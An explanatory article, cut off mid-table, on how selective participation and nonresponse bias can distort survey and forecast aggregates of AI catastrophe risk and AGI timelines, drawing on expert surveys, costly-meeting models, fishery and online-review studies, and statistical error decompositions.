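# How selective participation distorts aggregate estimates of AI risk and timelines

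## What are the aggregate estimates of AI risk and timelines, and whose answers do they contain?

Aggregate estimates of AI risk and timelines combine many people's judgements about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and when AI will be able to do everything that people can do. There are no past cases to calculate either from, so governments, companies and journalists who want a number rely on opinion. They usually see a single figure, such as 5% or 2047, rather than the hundreds or thousands of separate answers behind it.

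Each of those answers came from someone who chose to give it. Answering takes time, attention or money, and people with strong views may be more willing to spend them than people with mild views. If so, the combined figure can differ from what the whole group believes. This is called selective participation, which means that how likely people are to take part depends on the view the organisers want to measure, or on something correlated with it.

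### The two quantities

The risk figure is usually the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome. The best-known wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here includes futures in which people survive but no longer have a say in what happens to them. In another question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

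For timelines, the same survey used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Other forecasters prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses it to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Doing most work is a lower bar than doing every task, so a forecast date for AGI cannot be treated as a date for HLMI.

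### Where the figures come from

Surveys require the least from participants. An organiser invites a list of people, and those who accept answer a set of questions once, in a single sitting. They do have to give numerical answers about something they may never have thought about numerically. On HLMI, for instance, half of the 2023 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of its arrival, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

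AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest round on its home page in August 2026 had 1,580 respondents and a title ending "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large expert survey. Its main result, published in a journal in October 2025, was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, based on the 1,714 people who answered that question. In the 2022 round, the 50% date was 2060.

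Forecasting tournaments and platforms require more effort from participants. In a tournament, participants answer a long list of questions over weeks or months, often reading one another's arguments and revising their forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone with an account can pick a question, enter a probability or a date, and update it when the news changes. Organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known, so participants who want a good record have to keep returning to update theirs. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Their summary doesn't say how many people made these forecasts, a common omission when platform figures are quoted, which makes it hard to tell whose views they reflect.

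Small forecasting teams also publish some of the most current timelines. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

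Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Observers read the price as a probability, so a price of 69 cents for a contract that pays a dollar suggests 69%. A trader needs an account, funds and the patience to leave those funds tied up until the question resolves, and a large stake can move the price more than a small one. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets' central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s. On risk, the market evidence can be thin. On Manifold, which uses play money, a market titled *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* stood at 69%, apparently with 49 traders. That figure was the traders' estimate of the chance that the median respondent in the next AI Impacts survey would put extremely bad outcomes above 5%, not of the chance of such outcomes. To bet well, they had to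 guess who would answer the survey.

The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, whereas Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Comparing these estimates requires caution, even though the events are similar and the deadlines nearly coincide. Three years of AI progress separate the two, and the first came from 1,714 researchers who accepted an invitation, while the second came from six co-authors.

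### Whose answers are missing

The target population is everyone whose views an estimate is meant to represent, whether or not they answered. For the 2023 survey, it was researchers who had published in any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The respondents are the members of that population who replied. People speaking casually tend to treat the two groups as the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines after the survey's release, all reporting that "researchers think" there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey supports that claim about the respondents, but applying it to researchers at large requires assuming that those who didn't reply hold much the same views.

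People can be missing from survey results through unit nonresponse, which means not taking the survey at all, or item nonresponse, which means taking it but skipping a question. AI Impacts reports that 15% of the people it contacted for its 2023 survey took part. On average, 96% of the participants who saw an ordinary question answered it. Only 1,321 people answered the extinction question quoted earlier because the organisers randomly assigned different versions of it to different respondents, rather than because many people skipped it. A random subset differs from the rest only by chance, so the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

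The item-level gaps are small enough for a worst-case check. AI Impacts supposed that the least worried 5% of respondents had dropped out before the end, and that the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the second extinction question. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer was still 5%. No such check works for the unit-level gap, because when 85% of a group doesn't respond, the group's median could in principle lie almost anywhere.

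Nonresponse distorts a survey's average when people's opinions are correlated with their response propensity, the probability that they take part if invited. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 50%, so that their mean estimate is 14%. If one in ten of the first group replies and one in two of the second, the organisers receive eight answers of 5% and ten of 50%, with a mean of 30%. The 16-point difference is nonresponse bias, the gap between the respondents' result and the target population's that is due to who answered. If both groups had replied at the same rate, however low, the expected gap would have been zero.

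Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have no invitation list, so nobody can calculate what share of potential forecasters declined to take part. The matter is simpler for a team like Lifland and colleagues, whose six members report only their own views. Bias arises only if a reader takes those views to represent forecasters in general.

### Mean, median and log-odds

Organisers must combine the answers into one figure, and their method affects the result. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%. If the highest answer rises from 72% to 97%, the mean rises to 25% but the median stays at 5%.

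Real answers about AI risk have this lopsided shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a later sample with 1,321 answers to the extinction question, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The lower half of the respondents gave answers of 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4% to produce that mean. Because no answer can be below zero, answers can fall at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so the low answers cannot balance the high ones.

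Two sets of answers can have the same median but quite different upper halves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that on the question with five outcomes, the 2,704 responses again gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%, but a mean of only 9%. The five means add up to 100%, as each person's answers had to, but the five medians add up to 75%, so they can't be read as one coherent forecast.

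The mean and median also differ for dates, but here the mean is the less alarming figure. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012–2013 in which respondents could choose any year up to 5000. For a 50% chance of human-level AI, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. If one respondent in a hundred answers 5000 and the rest answer 2040, the mean moves about 30 years later while the median stays at 2040. Respondents could also tick "never", which an average of years cannot include.

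To get the 2047 figure, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. The figure is therefore not the mean or median of years that respondents chose. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls. Another summary is the tail share, the proportion of respondents at or above some threshold. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

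Percentages are not the only scale on which to compare opinions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so that 5% is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and 99% has log-odds of +4.6. The same change in probability shifts the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04.

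Who counts as extreme depends on the scale used. If the median estimate is 5%, a researcher who says 50% is further from it in percentage points than a sceptic who says 0.1% (45 versus 4.9), but the sceptic is further from it in log-odds (4.0 versus 2.9). A moderate view is one in the middle of the range of answers people gave, which need not be a low probability of catastrophe. In a group whose answers run from near zero to 90%, someone who says 15% may well be a moderate.

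### Representativeness, accuracy and framing

Arguments over these figures often mix up whether the respondents represent the group, whether the group is right, and whether the wording shaped the answers. Selective participation bears on the first question. Nonresponse bias is the gap between the survey's estimate and what the target population believes about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

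Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers can be wrong about the future. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it more. If researchers who expected rapid progress had been more likely to respond, the survey would have been less representative of the field but more accurate about what happened.

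The effect of wording is easier to isolate, because organisers can assign question versions at random. In the 2023 survey, respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they named years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks, but 2116 when it was about all occupations becoming fully automatable. Because the versions were randomly assigned, differences in who took part cannot explain gaps of that size. Wording also affects whether extinction comes up at all. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* drew on thousands of open-ended responses from AI researchers, whose worries were mostly more immediate and social.

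No comparable experiment can test whether respondents are representative, because nobody can randomly assign people to be the sort who answer surveys. In the 2023 survey, only 10% of 671 respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. This is weak, indirect evidence that the respondents were representative, since people tend to assume their own circle is typical.

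Comparisons between separate samples usually mix several differences together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or disempowerment before the event began, compared with 16.2% among the surveyed researchers. The audience was self-selected and came from a different population. It also saw a slightly altered question, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. Any of these differences could account for part of the 34-point gap, and the two averages alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

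## Why would the cost of taking part keep moderate views out?

A cost that everyone bears reduces the share of moderate views only if people who hold them gain less from taking part. Economists have described one way this can happen in a model of public meetings. People in the model attend to shift the decision, and those who already expect a decision close to the one they want have little reason to go.

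### Meetings that cost something to attend

In *Meetings with costly participation*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000) modelled a group that must choose a policy, in the simplest case a single number such as a tax rate. Each member has a favourite policy and decides separately whether to attend the meeting. The cost of attending is the same for everyone, and the outcome is a compromise among the attendees' favourites, such as their mean or median. If nobody attends, a default policy applies.

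Members dislike an outcome more the further it is from their favourite, and anyone who leaves the meeting moves the compromise away from what they want. The main results also assume that members equally dislike outcomes the same distance from their favourite in either direction, and that each extra step away bothers them at least as much as the one before. The economists then looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of attendance in which nobody would gain by changing their own decision while everyone else's stayed the same. This makes sense only if people know roughly who will come and what they want, perhaps because similar meetings have happened before.

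In these equilibria, a group of moderates does not take part. Someone whose preferred outcome is close to the expected compromise would barely move it by taking part. When the compromise is a mean, someone with a more distant preference can move it further and values each unit of movement at least as much, so they gain more for the same cost.

When the result is the mean of attendees' views, few people attend, because each person's influence shrinks as others join, until nobody's influence is worth the cost of attending. This limit on attendance doesn't depend on how many people could have come, so the share who attend falls towards zero as the population grows.

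The median behaves differently, because one person can sometimes move it a long way. *Understanding Participatory Democracy* (Osborne, 2000) gives the example of a school meeting about homework. Suppose a parent who wants no homework expects a median of 30 minutes a day, with other parents at 25 and 35. Attending would lower the median by at most 2.5 minutes. If instead five parents want no homework and five want three hours, the median is 90 minutes, and an eleventh parent who wants none would lower it to zero. People have a strong reason to attend only when there is a wide gap between the positions in the middle.

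Such a balance is easily upset, so the outcome under the median is unpredictable. If each of those ten parents had a 10% chance of a flat tyre on the way, the two camps would arrive in equal numbers only about 46% of the time. In every other case the median would be either no homework or three hours. Osborne and colleagues prove that the probability of an extreme outcome stays above some fixed level, however large the population and however rare the flat tyres. They also describe a real case from Rhode Island, where sport fishers and commercial fishers attended successive hearings in lopsided numbers, and policy swung from conservation to extraction.

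The 2000 paper wrongly stated that under the median the number of attendees must be even, with equal numbers on either side of a central gap. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2004), in a comment on *Meetings with costly participation*, constructed a counterexample with an odd number. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2005) accepted the correction in a reply also called *Meetings with Costly Participation* and worked out the missing cases. When the number is odd, one attendee's favourite is exactly the compromise, so not everyone present is an extremist. Nobody attends from a certain stretch of moderate positions even then, but that stretch lies to one side of the compromise instead of around it. The original claim holds if people's favourites are evenly spaced.

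### When the outcome is an average

Survey organisers also publish means and medians, so the model would apply to them if respondents answered in order to move the published figure. The mean is the easier case to calculate. Let *m* be the mean of *n* participants, including one whose view is *x*. Without that person the mean would be (*nm* − *x*)/(*n* − 1), so by withdrawing they would move it by

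|*x* − *m*| / (*n* − 1)

Suppose that people's losses are proportional to the distance between the mean and their own view, and measure the effort of attending as the smallest shift in the mean, in points, that would justify it. If there are 11 participants and that shift is 0.5 points, a participant attends only if they are at least 5 points from the mean, because leaving would move the mean by a tenth of their distance from it. Someone who is absent would be the twelfth participant and would move the mean by a twelfth of their distance from it, so they stay at home if they are less than 6 points away. Between 5 and 6 points, either choice can be stable.

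The same rule can be applied to a population of 101 people whose views are spread evenly from 0 to 100, one at each whole number, with a cost worth one point. In one equilibrium, 34 of them attend: everyone at 16 or below and everyone at 84 or above. If there are instead 1,001 people, spaced a tenth of a point apart, 48 attend, all within 2.3 points of one end or the other. The mean stays at 50 in both cases because the two sides balance. Someone who saw only the attendees would therefore get the average right but wrongly conclude that the population was polarized.

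The rule fails for large surveys. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 participants. If the cost of taking part were equivalent to shifting the mean by only 0.1 points, a person's answer would have to be about 278 points from the mean to justify taking part, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. On the survey's five-outcome question, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" was 9%. A researcher who answered 5% moved that mean by about 0.0015 points, and one who answered 100% moved it by only about 0.03.

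The model therefore predicts that almost nobody would answer such a survey, so it cannot by itself explain why thousands did. It also leaves out exaggeration. Nobody gains by misreporting their favourite answer when the survey reports the median, but if it reports the mean, a respondent who favours 20% and wants to raise the result could raise it more by answering 90%.

### A test on fishing firms

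The model is more likely to hold in small meetings that make real decisions. In a study also titled *Meetings with costly participation*, Turner and Weninger (2004) followed 87 firms in the US mid-Atlantic clam fishery. They recorded which firms attended each of 19 meetings between 1990 and 1998 where regulators discussed yearly catch limits. Their data covered every firm the rules affected, including those that never attended. Studies of volunteers usually lack data on those who don't take part.

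Turner and Weninger couldn't directly observe what each firm wanted, so they inferred it from what the firm owned. Some firms mainly held quota, the tradable right to a share of the catch, which becomes more valuable when the limit is tight. Others mainly owned boats and processing plants, which earn more when the limit is loose. They placed each firm on a scale from −1 (only quota) to 1 (only boats and plants). What firms said at the meetings mostly matched their places on the scale.

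Firms with positions towards either end attended more often than firms in the middle, after adjustments for size and distance from the meeting, but only in years when the limit was binding, meaning that the fleet caught all it was allowed to. When the limit was too loose to constrain anyone, the two kinds of firm had nothing to disagree about, and how extreme a firm's position was made no detectable difference to its attendance.

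The effect was large given how rarely firms attended. A firm with average characteristics had about a 1.2% chance of attending a given meeting. A typical move (one standard deviation) towards the boat-owning end of the scale raised that chance by 1.1 percentage points, and a typical move towards the quota-owning end raised it by 0.5 points. A typical increase in travel distance lowered it by 1.2 points.

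Firms that owned only quota did not fit the pattern. They were at the very end of the scale, yet only 7 of the 49 ever attended, compared with 20 of the other 38 firms. Turner and Weninger point out that these firms were small, and that many fishermen resented absentee quota owners, which would have made the meetings unpleasant for them. The finding about extreme positions depends on accounting for these firms separately in the regressions. Surveys can likewise lose one extreme instead of the middle if taking part is more burdensome for that extreme than for the other.

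Why firms attended is harder to establish. Larger firms may have come because they were better informed, and some firms may have wanted to find out what the regulators were planning. Turner and Weninger think it more likely that firms came to influence the limit, because firms argued openly for particular limits and industry members told the researchers that attending could change the outcome. However, their statistical tests for a link between who attended and how the limit changed were uninformative.

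### Reasons to answer when one answer hardly counts

One respondent among thousands has no comparable influence on a survey's result, so people who answer must have a reason that doesn't weaken as the number of respondents grows. Some may want to express a view, as voters do in elections they can't expect to swing. Others may find the topic interesting, want the payment, or reply out of courtesy to a colleague who asked.

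The result depends heavily on people's main motive for taking part. The wish to express a view is likely to grow with the strength of the view, so it could leave a survey of any size with few moderate answers. Researchers interested in AI risk may hold any opinion about it, but those who think the risk is negligible have less reason to be interested, so this motive could tilt the answers towards the worried. Courtesy and payment should appeal to moderates about as much as to anyone else.

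An example with invented numbers shows how these motives interact. Suppose the burden of answering varies between people from 0 to 10 units, with every value equally likely, and people answer when their motives outweigh it. Courtesy is worth 1 unit to everyone, and stating a view is worth 0.1 units for each point by which it differs from the middle of the range. Someone in the middle then has a 10% chance of answering, and someone 40 points away has a 50% chance. A payment worth 4 units to everyone raises these chances to 50% and 90%, so the person with the extreme view is 1.8 times as likely to answer as the moderate, instead of five times. The payment reduces the imbalance because it makes strength of feeling a smaller part of everyone's reason to answer.

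Payment is an old remedy for low attendance. Osborne and colleagues mention the assembly of ancient Athens, which drew at most about 6,000 of some 30,000 eligible citizens in the fifth century BC. In the next century, the city began paying attendees about a day's wage.

### What online reviews show

Online reviews resemble large surveys more closely than meetings do. People volunteer them in huge numbers, a single review rarely matters much once a product has many, and several companies have offered rewards for them. But a review describes an experience the writer has already had, unlike an AI forecast, which is a judgement about something nobody has seen.

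Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, applied almost the same arithmetic as the meeting model to book ratings on Amazon. A new rating moves the average by its distance from that average, divided by the new total number of ratings. They reasoned that people would be more willing to write a review when they disagreed with the displayed average. Across 16,454 bestselling books with at least 20 ratings, the average rating fell by about 0.4 stars between the first and the twentieth, and new ratings were increasingly far from the existing average. Later buyers may have been a different kind of reader, so this is only indirect evidence about motives.

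To vary the effort involved, the researchers used the film site IMDb, where users can just click on a score or also write a comment. They chose 50 of the highest-rated films and 50 of the lowest-rated. Commenters gave the best films lower scores than raters in general did, and gave the worst films higher ones. Part of this gap may come from how the films were picked, since any subgroup of raters will tend to look less extreme on films chosen for their extreme averages. If the rest is genuine, commenting attracted people who disagreed with the current average, and their opinions weren't necessarily extreme. For example, someone who gives a six to a film averaging nine out of ten has a moderate opinion that is far from the average.

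A study of the employer-review site Glassdoor comes closer to measuring who is missing. After visitors read three items, the site asks them to contribute something of their own in exchange for further access. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, compared reviews written in response to this request with volunteered ones, using 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016. After adjustment for reviewers' characteristics, volunteered reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The extra one-star and five-star reviews largely offset each other, so the average rating differed by only 0.035 stars. Even so, the two sets of reviews ranked some industries in a different order.

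Nobody knows what the employees who never reviewed would have written, so the researchers ran an experiment. They recruited 639 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them either to review their employer in order to be paid or to choose whether to write a review. Everyone in the compulsory groups complied, so their ratings could be used as a benchmark. When people had a choice and no extra reward, 67% wrote a review. Their ratings were lower than the compulsory ones, by just over half a star according to Chicago Booth Review's *Love It or Hate It?*. Satisfied employees had opted out more often, and the surplus of five-star ratings seen on Glassdoor did not appear. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that some employers encourage their staff to post praise on Glassdoor.

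The experiment also tested ways to get more people to write reviews. Adding 15 cents to the base payment of 20 cents raised the share who wrote one to 84%, while adding 5 cents made no meaningful difference. An appeal to help other job seekers raised the share to 82%, although the evidence for that increase was weaker. With the larger payment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between voluntary and compulsory ratings. That result is encouraging but not strong, because each group contained only about 50 people, and even without a reward the difference between the two distributions of ratings was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.074).

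The appeal to help others also lowered the ratings of people who had no choice about reviewing, so it must have changed people's answers as well as their willingness to give them. An organiser who invites AI researchers to help the public understand a grave risk could likewise change the answers they give.

Airbnb tested payment on a much larger scale. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment in which the company wrote to guests who had not yet reviewed their stay at a property with no reviews. It sent some guests a reminder and offered others a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate by 53%, and the average rating was lower. Less satisfied guests were evidently underrepresented in unpaid reviews, whereas in the Mechanical Turk experiment the more satisfied employees were missing. Even with the coupon, only 37% of stays produced a review.

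The extra reviews did not help later guests choose better. Fradkin and Holtz found no detectable effect on total nights booked, revenue or complaints, partly because most properties would soon have received other reviews anyway. A more representative set of answers may not change the decisions people base on it.

*Biases in online reputation systems*, a review of the empirical research (Sterner, 2026), concludes that collecting more ratings from the same self-selected group doesn't remove the bias, and the same applies to surveys. Organisers have to change who responds, for example by inviting people directly, which produced more moderate ratings in one study of hotel guests. Rewards can also change who responds, but they may attract careless answers or make people feel they owe a favourable one.

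### When silence carries information

In the meeting model, people want different outcomes. Researchers who answer questions about AI risk might instead all want an accurate public picture and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018) model this case separately in *Information aggregation with costly reporting*.

The world is in one of two states, which could stand for "dangerous" and "safe". Each member of a group privately receives a signal, a piece of evidence that may point strongly or weakly towards either state, and can either report it truthfully at a cost or stay silent. A moderator considers the reports and the number of people who stayed silent, then picks one of two options. Everyone agrees which option is right in each state.

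Only people with extreme signals report. In a large group, somebody is likely to hold very strong evidence, so weak evidence would hardly ever change the decision. People with weak signals therefore don't find reporting worth the effort, whereas moderates in the meeting model stay away because they are content with the outcome. The expected number of reports stays bounded however large the group becomes.

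In large groups, reports also come from only one side. Suppose the moderator will assume safety unless at least one person reports otherwise. People with strong evidence of danger then have a reason to speak, while people with strong evidence of safety can rely on the default. There is also an opposite equilibrium, in which the moderator assumes danger and people report only reassuring evidence. Readers therefore learn little from how extreme the reports are unless they also know which default people expected.

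Few people report, even in a large group. If the cost of reporting is 5% of the value of a correct decision, and the world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the expected number of reports approaches 1.5 as the group grows. The average is about three when the world is dangerous and almost zero when it is safe. In the limit, the moderator is always right when the world is safe and wrong 5% of the time when it is dangerous. These errors are unavoidable, because nobody would bear the cost of reporting if the moderator were almost certain to decide correctly without their report.

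This moderator treats silence as evidence, which people who summarise surveys normally don't do. When hundreds of people could have reported danger and none did, their silence is a reason to believe in safety. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes make a related point about planning meetings that only the strongest opponents of a building project attend. The audience is unrepresentative, but the developer still learns whether any neighbour is likely to sue.

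The inference works only if people stay silent for the reason the reader supposes. In the meeting model, a silent person probably holds a view close to the compromise. In the reporting model, a silent person has weak evidence or evidence that supports the default. Someone who ignored an emailed survey may have had either reason, or may never have opened the email.

### Four selection patterns

Selection has taken different forms in the studies so far. Among the clam firms, the cost of taking part reduced turnout among those with moderate views, but it also kept away firms that owned only quota. Volunteers were too extreme in both directions on Glassdoor, too critical on Mechanical Turk and too generous on Airbnb. A survey of AI researchers could be selective in at least four ways.

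In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 put the risk of catastrophe near zero, 60 put it at around 5%, and 20 put it at 50% or more.

| Pattern | Reply rates (near zero, around 5%, 50% or more) | Answers received |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20, 60, 20 |
| Both extremes over-represented | 40%, 10%, 40% | 8, 6, 8 |
| The worried over-represented | 10%, 20%, 40% | 2, 12, 8 |
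| Sceptics refusing | 5%, 20%, 20% | 1, 12, 4 |
| Busy or senior people missing | 15%, 15%, 15% | 3, 9, 3 |

If both extremes are over-represented, the answers include too few moderate views and are more spread out than the group's real views. Strong feelings would produce this pattern if confident sceptics were as keen to be heard as worried researchers. The shortage of moderate views is easier to see on the log-odds scale than on a chart in percentage points.

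If people are more likely to reply the more worried they are, the whole distribution shifts upwards. High answers become too common relative to middling ones, and middling answers relative to low ones. Interest in the topic could cause this, as could a sense of duty to warn people.

Sceptics may refuse to take part because they consider the question silly or don't want to lend it credibility by answering. Their absence also raises the average, but it removes only the low end and leaves the proportions among everyone else unchanged. In the table, there are still three answers around 5% for every answer of 50% or more, as in the full group. When the worried are over-represented, that ratio falls to 1.5 to one.

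Busy or senior people may not take part for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, much as some clam firms stayed away because of distance. If their views are like everyone else's, their absence reduces the number of answers but doesn't change how those answers are distributed. If senior researchers are more sceptical or more worried than junior ones, the result will resemble one of the other patterns, and organisers won't be able to identify the cause from the answers alone. They would have to compare the career stages of the people who replied with those of everyone they invited.

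The shape of the answers can't show whether selective participation caused the other patterns either, because nobody has the first row of the table for real researchers. A truly divided field would also produce few moderate answers, and a field in which few people consider the risk negligible would produce few answers near zero. Changes in the answers when replying becomes easier or better paid are more informative. New answers should fall mainly in the middle if both extremes were over-represented, and should be lower on average if worried researchers were over-represented. If sceptics were refusing on principle, a modest payment might change very little.

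## How far can uneven participation move a mean, a median and a tail share?

The error in a respondents' mean depends on what each person in the target population would answer and how likely they are to respond. Organisers never know both for everyone, but they can work out how uneven participation would have to be to produce an error of a given size.

### The error in the mean

Call person *i*'s answer *yᵢ* and their propensity *pᵢ*, and write *ȳ* and *p̄* for the averages across the whole population. Someone with a 20% chance of replying is twice as likely to appear among the respondents as someone with a 10% chance, so each answer counts in proportion to the propensity behind it. In a large population, the respondents' mean is therefore close to

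Σ*pᵢyᵢ* / Σ*pᵢ* = (average of *p* × *y*) / *p̄*

Subtracting the true mean, *ȳ*, gives the bias:

bias ≈ (average of *p* × *y* − *p̄* × *ȳ*) / *p̄* = Cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄*

The numerator is the covariance between propensity and answer. It is positive if people with high answers are more likely to reply than people with low ones, negative if they are less likely, and zero if answers and propensities are unrelated.

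In the earlier example, 80 researchers had an estimate of 5% and one in ten of them replied, while 20 had an estimate of 50% and one in two replied. The average of *p* × *y* is 5.4 points, the average propensity is 0.18 and the true mean is 14%. The covariance is therefore 5.4 − 0.18 × 14 = 2.88, and dividing it by 0.18 gives the same 16-point bias as before.

The covariance between people's likelihood of responding and their answers can differ by question, so the same survey can be badly biased on one question and accurate on another. If worry about catastrophe makes people more likely to reply but is unrelated to when they expect HLMI, the risk estimates will be too high but the dates will be accurate.

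### What a low response rate does and doesn't show

If both groups in the example became half as likely to reply, the response rate would fall from 18% to 9%. The covariance and the average propensity would both halve, so the bias would still be 16 points. The bias depends on how much propensities differ relative to their average.

A low average response rate leaves room for larger relative differences in how likely people are to reply. If the average is 80%, nobody can be more than 1.25 times as likely to reply as the average person, but if it is 15%, some people could be more than six times as likely. The bias in the respondents' mean equals the share of people who didn't reply multiplied by the gap between the respondents' mean and the nonrespondents' mean. A 10-point gap produces a bias of 2 points when 20% don't reply and 8.5 points when 85% don't reply.

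A survey's response rate is a poor predictor of its nonresponse bias. Groves and Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 specialised studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). The same review describes two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One used Pew's usual five-day method and got a 25% response rate, and the other used a more rigorous method and got 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

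Other surveys had substantial bias despite much higher response rates. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the census, which had a 96.5% response rate. In the United States, people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so estimates of volunteering tend to be too high. This example comes from a survey about how people spend their time, which suggests a trait can affect participation even when it isn't the survey's advertised subject.

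US government rules require an agency to analyse nonresponse bias if it expects a survey's response rate to fall below 80%, but a lower rate doesn't disqualify the survey. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, so it would need such an analysis by that standard. The response rate alone doesn't show whether the survey's answers are too high, too low or about right.

### Why more answers do not cure it

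The covariance formula becomes exact if each person's propensity is replaced with a record of what they actually did: 1 if they replied and 0 if they didn't. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used this version to split the error into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that replied, *σ* is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population, and *ρ* is the correlation between replying and the answer. The equation holds however the respondents came to take part, provided they report their views correctly.

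The number of respondents matters only as a fraction of the population. If organisers email twice as many researchers and get the same response rate and the same correlation, they receive twice as many answers with the same error. The usual margin of error still shrinks by about 30%, because its formula assumes random sampling. Meng describes this paradox, in which more data makes an estimate look more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

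In a large population, even a very small correlation between people's answers and whether they respond can make an estimate much less accurate. Meng used a survey taken around the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation of that size, an estimate of Trump's vote share based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on a random sample of about 400.

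The population of AI researchers is far smaller, so a correlation that tiny would hardly matter. Suppose instead that the correlation in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 0.05, which is still weak by ordinary standards. With a 15% response rate, the middle factor is about 2.4. On the extinction question, the standard deviation among respondents was 23 points. If it was the same across the population, the survey mean would be too high by 0.05 × 2.4 × 23, or about 2.7 points. The true mean would then be about 13.5% rather than the reported 16.2%, and the survey's 2,778 participants would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 70 researchers chosen at random.

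Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the answers alone, because they come only from people who replied. Meng worked backwards from an official election count, which shows how the whole population voted. No such count will ever exist for what AI researchers believed in 2023, so any figure for their *ρ* has to come from indirect evidence.

### Losing the middle

So far the error has been in the mean. The median and the tail share respond differently and can move in the opposite direction from the mean. For example, suppose 1,000 researchers each hold one of four answers, and those with the lowest or highest answer are four times as likely to reply as those with the middle two.

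| Answer | Researchers | Reply rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 5% | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The 110 respondents look quite different from the group they came from:

| Summary | All 1,000 researchers | The 110 respondents |
|---|---|---|
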